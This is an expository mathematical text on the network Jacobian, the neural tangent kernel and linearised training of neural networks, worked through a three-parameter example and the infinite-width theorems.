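# The Jacobian of a Neural Network as a Feature Matrix: Linearised Training and Gradient Noise

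## The Jacobian of a network's outputs as a feature matrix

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output, where θ denotes the network's parameters, the p numbers that training adjusts. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on the training examples with respect to its parameters. It has one row for each example and one column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one parameter changes.

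J has the same layout as the data matrix of a linear regression, which has a row for each example and a column for each measured quantity. Under squared loss, replacing the data matrix with J turns the formulas for training a regression into those for training a network. The only difference is that J changes as the parameters change. Much of the theory of neural network training concerns how much J changes and what follows when it changes very little. J also appears in the covariance of the random error in each step of stochastic gradient descent.

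### Residuals, loss and gradient

Suppose the training set has n examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i, and the network returns a single number. The residual of example i is the output minus the target,

r_i = f(x_i; θ) − y_i,

and the squared loss adds up the squares of the residuals:

L(θ) = (r_1² + … + r_n²)/(2n) = |r|²/(2n).

The 2 is included so that it cancels when we differentiate. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly stepping against its gradient, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Each step uses every training example, which takes a lot of computation when n is large. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a batch of B examples at random, with replacement, and steps against the gradient of the loss on that batch. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but the two can differ substantially in any one step.

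By the chain rule, the derivative of r_i²/2 with respect to θ is r_i g_i, where g_i = ∇f(x_i; θ) is the vector of p derivatives of the network's output on example i. The number r_i measures how wrong the output is. The vector g_i does not involve the target at all, and depends only on the input, the architecture and the current parameters. (The phrase "per-example gradient" can mean either g_i or the product r_i g_i, which is the gradient of that example's loss. The rows of J are the bare g_i.) With g_1, …, g_n as the rows of the n by p matrix J, the sum over examples becomes

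∇L(θ) = (r_1 g_1 + … + r_n g_n)/n = Jᵀr/n.

### A network with three parameters

For example, f(x) = abx + c, with parameters θ = (a, b, c), is a two-layer network with one unit per layer, no nonlinearity, and an offset at the output. Its output is a straight line in x but is not linear in the parameters, because a and b multiply each other. The derivatives with respect to a, b and c are bx, ax and 1. We set a = b = 1 and c = 0, and use two training examples.

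| Input x | Target | Output | Residual | Row of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |

The loss is (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, and the gradient Jᵀr/n is (−1, −1, −1.5). With a batch size of one, the SGD gradient is either (−2, −2, −2) or (0, 0, −1) with equal probability, and these average to the full gradient. The row of J for x = 1 is (b, a, 1), so it changes when a or b changes. The row for x = 0 is (0, 0, 1) for all parameter values.

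### Why "feature"

In linear regression the model is f(x; w) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of features of the input, such as its raw coordinates or their squares. If the rows of a matrix X are the feature vectors of the n examples, the residuals are r = Xw − y and the gradient of the squared loss is Xᵀr/n. This is the network formula with X in place of J. The two match because the derivative of w·φ(x) with respect to w is φ(x), so the Jacobian of a linear model is its data matrix X at every value of w.

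For a network, the same statement holds only locally. If the parameters move by a small amount δ, the output on example i becomes approximately f(x_i; θ) + g_i·δ. This is a linear regression model in δ, with feature vector g_i and constant f(x_i; θ). Freezing J at its current value and using this formula for all δ gives the linearised network. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) accordingly works through least squares first, then substitutes the Jacobian for the data matrix and calls the rows of J tangent feature vectors.

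Zhao also discusses an intermediate case, the random-features model, in which a network with one hidden layer keeps its random hidden weights fixed and trains only the output weights. The output is linear in the trained weights, so J is exactly constant, and its columns are the activations of the hidden units. When all the weights are trained, J keeps those columns and gains one for every other parameter. The tangent features of a network therefore include the activations of its last hidden layer, which people in deep learning more often call "features".

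The analogy with regression is imperfect because the features g_i depend on the parameters that training adjusts, whereas a regression analyst chooses the features before fitting. Whether the g_i stay fixed during training has to be checked for each network and training method.

### Two square matrices built from J

The n by n matrix K = JJᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry K_ij is the inner product g_i·g_j of the gradient vectors of examples i and j. A kernel in this sense measures the similarity between two inputs, and two inputs are similar under the NTK if the same small parameter changes move both outputs.

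K matters because it lets us describe training without tracking the parameters. A gradient step changes θ by −ηJᵀr/n, so to first order it changes the outputs by −ηJJᵀr/n = −ηKr/n. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, uses the same approach for continuous-time training and describes it as moving from weight space to function space. On a fixed training set, the function reduces to its n outputs, which form a point in output space. The loss is a convex quadratic in output space, and any further complexity in its dependence on the p parameters comes from the map from parameters to outputs.

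In the small example, K = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]. To first order, a step with η = 0.1 should raise the outputs by 0.35 and 0.15, to 1.35 and 0.15. The actual outputs after the step are 1.36 and 0.15. The 0.01 difference is the product of the changes in a and b, which a first-order formula leaves out.

K is a sum of one matrix per parameter, because an inner product is a sum over coordinates. Here a and b each contribute [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and c contributes [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Only the shared offset c contributes to the off-diagonal entry, through which an error on one example affects the output on the other.

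Multiplying in the other order, and dividing by n, gives the p by p Gauss-Newton matrix G = JᵀJ/n. It is one part of the curvature of the loss. Differentiating Jᵀr/n once more gives the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

Hessian of L = G + (1/n) Σ r_i ∇²f(x_i; θ).

*On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs* (2020) gives this decomposition for general nonlinear least squares, without the factor 1/n. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps G and drops the sum. This is accurate when the residuals are near zero or the network is nearly linear in its parameters, but it can be quite wrong otherwise. In the example, raising a and lowering b by equal amounts leaves the product ab unchanged to first order, so G has zero curvature in that direction. The full Hessian has a curvature of 1 there, because the product falls at second order, which increases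 the error on x = 1, where the output is already too low.

K and G have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to the factor n. If Ku = λu with λ and u nonzero, then G(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu)/n = (λ/n)Jᵀu. Jᵀu is nonzero because its squared length is λ|u|², so it is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ/n. By the same argument, if v is an eigenvector of G with nonzero eigenvalue μ, then Jv is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue nμ. In the example, the eigenvalues of K are 2 + √2 and 2 − √2, about 3.41 and 0.59. Those of G are half as large, about 1.71 and 0.29, plus a zero for the direction in which changes to a and b cancel. When a network has more parameters than training examples, K is smaller than G, but its eigenvalues still determine all of G's nonzero curvature.

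### The singular value decomposition of J

The singular value decomposition of J gives both sets of eigenvectors. It writes J as a sum of terms s_k u_k v_kᵀ, where the singular values s_k are positive, the left vectors u_k are perpendicular unit vectors with n entries, and the right vectors v_k are perpendicular unit vectors with p entries. Each left vector is a pattern of output changes across the examples, and each right vector is a direction in parameter space. Moving the parameters a small distance t along v_k changes the outputs by t·s_k·u_k. The eigenvalues of K are s_k², and those of G are s_k²/n.

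For the small network the decomposition has two terms.

| Singular value | Left vector (x = 1, x = 0) | Right vector (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | (0.92, 0.38) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.71) |
| 0.77 | (−0.38, 0.92) | (−0.50, −0.50, 0.71) |

Raising all three parameters together increases both outputs, mostly the one at x = 1. Raising c while lowering a and b tilts the line, increasing the output at x = 0 and decreasing the output at x = 1, with less than half the effect per unit of parameter movement. The pattern with the larger singular value accounts for 99.5% of the squared length of the residual (−2, −1). This alignment is favourable because, as Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, a gradient step removes much of the error when the residual lines up with the top singular vectors of the Jacobian.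 They call the span of the left singular vectors with singular values above a chosen cutoff the information space, and the rest of output space the nuisance space. In their experiments on deep networks, J had a few large singular values and many small ones.

Small singular values correspond to parameter directions that barely affect the outputs, and these directions depend on the data. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed the Jacobian of a small, randomly initialised classifier of handwritten digits. On real test images, about 600 of its singular values were extremely small. On images of white noise, the singular values dropped sharply only at the last 65. Those 65 presumably correspond to directions that raise all ten class scores equally, which doesn't change the log-probabilities used as outputs in the Jacobian. A network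 with 64 hidden units has 64 such directions in its output weights and one in its output biases. The other small values would then come from regularities in real images.

### Names and conventions

The literature has several names for these objects. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, also use "tangent features", while Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, call g_i the "neural tangent feature". Belrose and Scherlis call J the parameter-function Jacobian to distinguish it from the training Jacobian, the p by p matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones.

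Some authors transpose the matrix. Lou and colleagues put the gradient vectors in columns, so their feature matrix Ψ is Jᵀ and their kernel is ΨᵀΨ. The n by n product is the kernel under either convention. Oymak and colleagues leave the 1/n out of the loss, so their gradient is Jᵀr. Learning rates with and without the 1/n differ by a factor of n.

A network with m outputs, such as a classifier with m classes, has m gradient vectors per example, so J has nm rows. The formula Jᵀr/n still holds if r lists all nm residuals. The kernel has an m by m block for each pair of examples instead of a single number. For losses other than squared error, the curvature also involves H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (2011) uses JᵀHJ and still calls it the Gauss-Newton matrix.

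### Where the matrix and its name come from

People used the Jacobian to fit nonlinear models long before neural networks existed. Carl Friedrich Gauss published the Gauss-Newton method in 1809, in a work on the motion of celestial bodies. The method replaces the model with its first-order expansion, solves the resulting linear regression exactly, moves the parameters by −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr, and repeats. The inverse may not exist, as in the three-parameter example, where trading a against b has no first-order effect. The Levenberg-Marquardt variant avoids this problem by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to JᵀJ.

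Hagan and Menhaj (1994), in *Training feedforward networks with the Marquardt algorithm*, brought this variant to neural networks by combining it with backpropagation. On several function-approximation problems it was much more efficient than a conjugate gradient method or gradient descent with a variable learning rate, provided the network had no more than a few hundred weights. MATLAB's Neural Network Toolbox later included it, and the toolbox's *Levenberg-Marquardt (trainlm)* (2005) page describes a Jacobian of the network's errors with respect to its weights and biases, which is J up to sign because the targets are constants. For larger networks, researchers turned to approximating the curvature without storing it. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, treats the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix as a well-established substitute for the Hessian.

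All of this work used J to choose better steps. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead used it to analyse ordinary gradient descent, and named the product JJᵀ the neural tangent kernel. They defined the kernel for any pair of inputs, in the training set or not, as a sum over parameters of products of output derivatives. In a finite network, the kernel is random at initialisation, because the starting weights are random, and it changes during training. Their central result was that in fully connected networks, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel becomes deterministic at initialisation and stays constant during training.

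## How a linearised network trains

The linearised network keeps J fixed at its value at a starting point θ₀. Its output on any input x is f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·δ, where δ is the change in the parameters from θ₀ and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. The output is linear in δ but can still be a complicated function of x. J stays nearly fixed when very wide networks train, and for now we assume it is fixed. Training under squared loss is then a linear regression, and we can write down its whole course exactly.

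### The solution under gradient flow

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. The parameters move continuously against the gradient, dθ/dt = −Jᵀr/n, and k steps with a small learning rate η correspond roughly to a time t = kη. The linearised outputs change by J times the change in the parameters, so the residual obeys

dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr/n = −Kr/n.

Since K is constant, the solution is

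r(t) = exp(−Kt/n) r(0).

The exponential of a matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix itself, with each eigenvalue exponentiated. Integrating −Jᵀr/n over time gives the parameters:

δ(t) = −JᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt/n)) r(0).

For the prediction at a new input x, let k(x) = J g(x), the list of inner products between g(x) and the gradient vectors of the n training examples. Then

f_lin(x, t) = f(x; θ₀) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt/n)) r(0).

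Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive the same three formulas, but without the n because they use the total loss instead of the mean. With these formulas, we can compute the linearised network's prediction at any point in training without training it. Researchers have used the same approach to predict how long pretrained networks take to fine-tune. The slowest step is inverting K, which takes time proportional to n³ (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*).

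K⁻¹ exists only if the rows of J are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. If two examples have the same input but different targets, K is singular and no change of parameters fits both. The part of the residual that K maps to zero then never changes during training. The formulas still hold if we replace K⁻¹ with the pseudo-inverse, which maps this part to zero and inverts K on the remaining directions.

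### Where training ends

As t grows, the exponential decays to zero and the parameter change δ approaches −JᵀK⁻¹r(0). When p is larger than n, many other changes would fit the targets equally well, and gradient flow converges to the shortest. Every gradient Jᵀr/n is a linear combination of the rows of J, so δ is too. Any other exact fit has the form δ + z, where δ is now the limit and Jz = 0. Then z is perpendicular to every row of J, and hence to δ, so |δ + z|² = |δ|² + |z|².

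In the three-parameter example, the linearised network fits the targets exactly when the changes in a and b add up to 1 and the change in c is 1. Gradient flow changes a and b equally and ends at δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1), with squared length 1.5. Leaving b unchanged, with δ = (1, 0, 1), would also fit both targets, but the squared length would be 2.

The limiting prediction is f(x; θ₀) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r(0), a form of kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, choosing the weights so that the predictions match the training targets. Here it fits the targets minus the initial outputs, and the initial function is then added back. In the example, k(x) = (2x + 1, 1) and both weights are 0.5, so the prediction is x + 0.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 2x + 1, the line through the two training points.

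Kernel regression usually includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Jacot and colleagues show that the part of the limit that depends on the targets is kernel ridge regression with the penalty taken to zero. The rest comes from the random initial function. It is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere, so networks that start from different random weights can agree on the training set and disagree on new inputs, even if they share the same K. As Halverson notes, averaging over initialisations whose mean output is zero removes this part and leaves plain kernel regression on the targets. Lee and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit, the spread across initialisations can be read as a Bayesian uncertainty if only the last layer trains, but not in general if all the layers do.

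### Fast and slow patterns

The eigenvectors u_k of K split the residual into n patterns that evolve independently. If λ_k is the eigenvalue of u_k,

r(t) = Σ exp(−λ_k t/n) (u_k·r(0)) u_k.

The error along each pattern decays at the rate λ_k/n, so training removes errors along large-eigenvalue patterns first. In the example, the rates are 1.707 and 0.293, so the errors halve every 0.41 and 2.37 units of time. About 4.975 of the initial squared residual of 5 lies in the fast pattern and 0.025 in the slow one.

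| Time | Fast part of \|r\|² | Slow part of \|r\|² | Linearised output at x = 1 | Linearised output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.975 | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.014 | 2.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 2.97 | 0.89 |
| 5 | < 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.01 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The slow pattern starts 200 times smaller than the fast one but makes up most of the remaining error from about t = 1.9. The output at x = 1 passes its target at about t = 2.5 and then comes back, while the loss falls throughout. The error along each eigenvector only shrinks, but the error in each output is a mixture of two such components that shrink at different rates, so it can change sign.

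Slow patterns also require more parameter movement to remove the same amount of error. Removing the component u_k·r(0) moves the parameters a distance of |u_k·r(0)|/s_k, where s_k is the singular value. In the example, the slow pattern holds 0.5% of the squared residual but accounts for 2.9% of the squared movement. In a network with many tiny singular values, this imbalance can be so large that a small amount of noise in the targets causes most of the movement.

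Jacot and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of K/n for a network of width 10,000 on 512 handwritten digits, and the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was almost constant across the images, so a network of this kind learns the average target about 42 times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. This gap depends on design choices as well as data. Increasing the scale of the bias terms from 0.1 to 1 made the gap about ten times larger.

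They also tested the predicted decay directly by setting the target to the initial function plus a multiple of the second pattern. A linearised network would then move towards the target in a straight line in output space, at a known exponential rate. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all roughly followed this prediction, and the wider ones strayed less from the line. The narrower networks converged faster than predicted, which the authors suggest is because their kernels grew during training.

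### The largest stable learning rate

Real training takes steps of finite size. For a linearised network, a full-batch step changes the residual to

r ← (I − ηK/n) r,

so each pattern's component is multiplied by 1 − ηλ_k/n. The component shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive eigenvalues that means η < 2n/λ_k, and the largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit:

η < 2/λ_max(K/n).

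K/n and G have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so this is the familiar rule that the learning rate must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The rule applies to full-batch steps, and minibatch noise can make training unstable at smaller learning rates.

In the example, the limit on the learning rate is 2/1.707, or about 1.17. With η = 0.1 the factors are 0.83 and 0.97. Between η = 0.59 and the limit, the fast component overshoots and changes sign at every step but still converges. With η = 1 the factors are −0.71 and 0.71, so both components shrink equally fast, and any other learning rate makes one of them shrink more slowly. With η = 1.2 the fast factor is −1.05 and the loss eventually grows without bound.

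The value 1 is also the threshold in Lee and colleagues' theorem about wide networks, when restated for the mean loss. They require η to be below 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which is slightly stricter than stability needs.

Even at the largest stable learning rate, each step multiplies the slowest pattern of error by 1 − 2λ_min/λ_max. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

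A linearised network cannot recover from too large a learning rate, because its K never changes, but a real network sometimes can. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a close relative of the running example. Its output at x = 1 is a sum of products u_i v_i over m hidden units, divided by √m, and it has one training example with input 1 and target 0. K is then a single number λ, and gradient descent follows two exact equations:

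f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

Linearising drops the term η²f²/m from the first equation and keeps λ constant. In the full network, if η is between 2/λ and 4/λ at initialisation, the output grows at first, as it would in the linearised network. But λ also decreases, by an amount that grows with f² (second equation). Once f² is comparable to m, λ falls to about 2/η, and the output then shrinks to its target. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, and it takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width. If η is above 4/λ, the loss diverges. In deep ReLU networks they found an upper limit of about 12 divided by the initial top eigenvalue, and test performance was often best at learning rates between 2/λ and this upper limit.

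In the running example, the curvature increases instead, because fitting the targets requires the product ab to rise from 1 to 2. Any exact fit of the true network has ab = 2 and c = 1, and the flattest of these has a = b = √2. At that fit, K = [[5, 1], [1, 1]] and the largest eigenvalue of K/n is 2.62, up from 1.71, so the stability limit on η falls from 1.17 to 0.76. With η = 1, the linearised network converges as fast as it can, but the true network cannot settle stably at any minimum, because the limit is below 1 even at the flattest one.

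### Early stopping and weight decay

If we stop training at time t, the network has removed a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_k t/n) of the error along pattern k. This fraction is close to 1 where λ_k is much larger than n/t and close to 0 where it is much smaller, so early stopping mainly fits the patterns with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues argue that this reduces overfitting, because the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. That is an empirical claim about data, and if the useful signal lies in a small-eigenvalue pattern, stopping early discards it.

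Discrete steps give a similar filter. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) uses this filter form of gradient descent on a two-layer network's kernel to derive a stopping rule with statistical guarantees. The rule is based on the discrepancy principle, which stops an iterative method once the residual falls to about the noise level of the data. For networks in the kernel regime, the rule needs only a correction that is logarithmic in the width. Martin Xavier (2024), in *One-Step Early Stopping Strategy using Neural Tangent Kernel Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, instead estimates the best stopping time in advance from the initial errors and the kernel's eigenvalues. He models the loss on new data as the training loss, which falls during training, plus a generalisation term, which rises.

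Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the parameters. The simplest version for a linearised network adds (γ/2)|δ|² to the loss, penalising distance from the starting point. Setting the gradient to zero gives

δ = −Jᵀ(K + nγI)⁻¹ r(0),

which is kernel ridge regression with ridge nγ. It removes a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + nγ) of the error along each pattern. When λ_k is small, this is about the same as stopping early at t = 1/γ, though the two filters differ elsewhere. In the example with γ = 1, weight decay removes 63% of the fast component and 23% of the slow one. Stopping at t = 1 removes 82% and 25%.

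Ordinary weight decay penalises |θ|² and pulls the parameters towards zero instead of θ₀. The data loss has no gradient along directions z with Jz = 0, so the components of θ in those directions decay to zero at rate γ. For a real network, this can move the parameters far from θ₀, making the expansion around θ₀ unreliable after a time of order 1/γ.

### Momentum

Momentum adds to each step a multiple β of the previous step. In the linearised network the residual then follows

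r_{k+1} = r_k + β(r_k − r_{k−1}) − ηKr_k/n,

which is the equation of Lee and colleagues for the outputs, rewritten for the residual. The patterns still evolve independently, but each now behaves like a damped oscillator. Solving the recurrence shows that the stability limit rises from 2/λ_max(K/n) to 2(1 + β)/λ_max(K/n). For a common choice, β = 0.9, this is almost twice as large.

When ηλ_k/n lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)², pattern k shrinks by a factor of about √β per step, whatever its eigenvalue. In the example with η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, both patterns are in this range and shrink by a factor of about 0.95 per step. Without momentum the factors were 0.83 and 0.97, so momentum slows the decay of the fast pattern and speeds up the decay of the slow one. Shrinking the slow pattern a hundredfold takes roughly 90 steps instead of 155.

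The endpoint is the same, because each step is still a combination of the rows of J. This argument doesn't hold for optimisers that rescale each parameter separately, such as Adam. Zhao points out that these optimisers change the norm in which descent takes place and can reach different interpolating solutions.

### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss. With two classes, labels y of 0 or 1, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) as the predicted probability of class 1, the linearised outputs on the training set obey

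df/dt = −K(σ(f) − y)/n.

The only change from squared loss is that σ(f) replaces f, which makes the equation nonlinear. The components of f along the eigenvectors of K no longer evolve independently, because σ acts on each output separately and so mixes them. The equation has no closed-form solution, so Lee and colleagues solve it numerically.

Training also has no finite endpoint if K is invertible, because σ(f) never reaches 0 or 1. For a single example with label 1 and kernel value κ, df/dt is approximately κe^(−f) once f is large, so f grows like log(κt). This growth is slow but never stops, so the parameters have to keep moving.

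This is a problem for the assumption that J is fixed. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that for fully connected and residual networks trained with cross-entropy, the kernel cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all time at any finite width. If it did, its smallest eigenvalue would remain above some positive number, so the parameters would diverge and the kernel could not stay close. For a fixed training time, the approximation can still improve with width. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the linearised and original networks agreed well on handwritten digits under cross-entropy. The late-time error was much worse when the two networks had separated before the steady growth began, and the separation came later in wider networks.

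Cross-entropy allows a larger learning rate than squared loss. The curvature of each example's loss with respect to its output is σ(1 − σ), where σ is the predicted probability. This is at most 1/4, so training the linearised network is stable if η < 8/λ_max(K/n). The curvature falls towards zero as the classifier becomes confident.

### The linearisation error in the example

Under squared loss, the linearised example ends at δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1). Its output at x = 1 is the initial 1 plus 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, which is exactly 3. If we put the same parameters, a = b = 1.5 and c = 1, into the true network, it outputs 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25. Writing Δa and Δb for the changes in a and b,

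ab = (1 + Δa)(1 + Δb) = 1 + Δa + Δb + ΔaΔb,

and the linearised network leaves out ΔaΔb = 0.25. At x = 0 the two agree, since a and b have no effect there. At other inputs the gap is 0.25x, so it grows as we move away from zero, and at x = 2 the linearised network gives 5 while the true one gives 5.5.

The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) expand the effect of one gradient step on the outputs of a general network. The second-order term is proportional to η² and involves the network's second derivatives with respect to pairs of parameters. In the example, the only nonzero second derivative is the one for a and b, which equals x, and the expansion stops at second order. The second-order term accounts for the 0.01 error in the first step with η = 0.1.

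Smaller steps do not remove the final gap. The total second-order error over training goes to zero with η, but the true network's J changes as its parameters move, while the linearised network's J stays fixed. Gradient flow on the true network keeps a = b, because they start equal and receive equal gradients, and ends at a = b = √2 ≈ 1.41 with c = 1. a and b each change by 0.41 instead of 0.5 because each has more effect on the output as the other grows.

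Both versions end up with the function 2x + 1, but only because just one line passes through two points. In a network that can fit the data in many ways, the two versions could also differ in their predictions at new inputs.

The error depends on how far the outputs have to move. The output at x = 1 had to rise by 2, and the error of 0.25 is 12.5% of that. If the initial residuals were a tenth as large, the parameter changes would be a tenth as large and their product a hundredth as large. The error would then be 0.0025 on a change of 0.2, or 1.25%.

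## Why the Jacobian stays nearly fixed in very wide networks

The linearisation error of 0.25 in the three-parameter example is the product of the changes in a and b. That network has one hidden unit, so a single pair of weights must produce the whole change in slope. In a wide network, many units share the change, so each weight moves less and the products that the linearisation omits become small.

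### A two-layer network of width m

Take a network with m hidden units whose input x is a single number:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ v_i σ(w_i x).

Hidden unit i has an input weight w_i, an output weight v_i and the nonlinearity σ. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum over the m hidden units has a typical size proportional to √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the initial output about the same size at every width.

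The row of J for input x has two entries per unit:

∂f/∂v_i = σ(w_i x)/√m

∂f/∂w_i = v_i σ′(w_i x) x/√m.

Every entry is of order 1/√m, but there are 2m of them, so the length of the row is of order 1. The inner product of the rows for x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ [σ(w_i x) σ(w_i x′) + v_i² σ′(w_i x) σ′(w_i x′) x x′].

This is an average over m independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows, with random deviations of order 1/√m. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore have almost the same K, although their Jacobians are quite different entry by entry.

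When the network is trained on a fixed set of examples, the loss gradient for each weight is an average of residuals times entries of J, so it is of order 1/√m. K is of order 1, so the residuals decay at a rate that does not depend on m, and each weight moves by about 1/√m in total. Each unit's term in K then changes by about 1/√m, so K changes by at most that order. The output can still change by an amount of order 1, because 2m weights each contribute about 1/m.

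K usually changes by even less. To first order, the change in each unit's term is an odd function of v_i. If v_i is equally likely to be positive or negative, these changes mostly cancel across units, and the change in K is closer to 1/m.

We can see this by widening the running example. We replace abx with (1/√m) Σ w_i v_i x and keep the offset c. Every weight starts at 1 or −1. The two weights have the same sign in (m + √m)/2 of the units and opposite signs in the other (m − √m)/2. Width 1 is the original network. At every width m that is a perfect square, the initial outputs are again 1 and 0 and K is again [[3, 1], [1, 1]], so the linearised outputs change in exactly the same way during training. The linearised solution changes each weight by 0.5/√m. Both weights grow in magnitude in same-sign units and shrink in opposite-sign units, so the two groups' effects on K nearly cancel.

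| Width | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Change in each weight | K(1, 1), initially 3, at the linearised solution | Linearisation error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.625 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.05 | 3.025 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 4,950 | 0.005 | 3.00025 | 0.000025 |

### The theorems for deep networks

Jacot and colleagues proved two results for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The first is about K at initialisation. If the slope of the nonlinearity is bounded, K converges to a deterministic limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In their proof the layers widen one after another, so the first is already infinite when the second starts to grow. The limit depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights and biases, and a recursion gives it layer by layer:

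K_{l+1}(x, x′) = K_l(x, x′) D_{l+1}(x, x′) + A_{l+1}(x, x′).

A is the expected product of the activations for the two inputs, plus a constant for the biases, and D is the expected product of the slopes σ′. The formula for the two-layer network has the same two parts. A comes from the last layer of weights, and the other term comes from all the earlier layers.

The second result is that K stays at its initial limit over any fixed period of training. It assumes gradient flow, a finite dataset, a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, and that the size of the residuals, added up over training, stays bounded as the width grows. The last assumption holds for squared loss because the residuals only shrink. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence in m. In the paper's experiment with a network of depth 4, K grew noticeably over 200 steps at width 500 and hardly changed at width 10,000.

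Lee and colleagues proved a version with a convergence rate that holds for all training times and for steps of finite size. For full-batch gradient descent on squared loss, the gap between the true and linearised outputs is at most a constant divided by √m, with probability close to 1. The change in K has a bound of the same order. The learning rate must be below the threshold given in the last section, calculated from the eigenvalues of the limiting K/n. The hidden layers must have equal widths, or widths in fixed proportions. The training inputs must be distinct, and the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting K must be positive. The slope of the nonlinearity must also change smoothly, which excludes the ReLU function max(0, z). Many of their experiments use ReLU anyway, and the results agree closely with the linearised predictions.

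The proof looks circular, because K stays fixed if the weights move little, the weights move little if the residuals decay quickly, and the residuals decay quickly if K stays close to its initial value. To avoid this, the proof takes a ball around θ₀ of radius 3MR₀/λ_min, where R₀ bounds the initial length of the residual vector, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting K, and the constant M bounds both the size of J and √m times its rate of change. While the weights are in the ball, J changes by at most order 1/√m, so for large m the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ_min/3. The residuals then shrink by at least a fixed factor per step, so the total distance the weights travel is at most the sum of a geometric series. That sum equals the radius of the ball, so the weights never leave it.

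In practice the agreement can be better than the theorem guarantees. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, the change in K fell roughly as 1/m, in line with the cancellation argument above. The gap between a finite network's initial K and the infinite-width limit falls more slowly, as 1/√m, so in their experiments a network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the limiting kernel did.

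### Curvature that is small relative to J

Linearisation drops the second-order term δᵀHδ/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain the constant kernel K by the size of H. If the largest eigenvalue of H (in absolute value) is below ε everywhere within a distance R of θ₀, then K changes by at most order εR in that region.

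In the two-layer network, H splits into m separate 2 by 2 blocks, because each w_i interacts only with itself and its own v_i. The size of H is the size of its largest block, which is of order 1/√m. The length of the gradient is of order 1, because all the units contribute to it. Widening the network therefore makes the curvature small relative to the slope. Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks whose last layer is linear.

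On their account, J stays nearly fixed because H is small, not because the weights hardly move, which is a common explanation. Each weight moves very little, but the total distance the weights travel does not shrink with width. To change an output by r, the parameters must travel at least |r| divided by the largest gradient length along the way. In the widened example, the squared distance is 1.5 at every width, the same as in the original network. The second-order term depends on this total distance, so it is small only because H is small.

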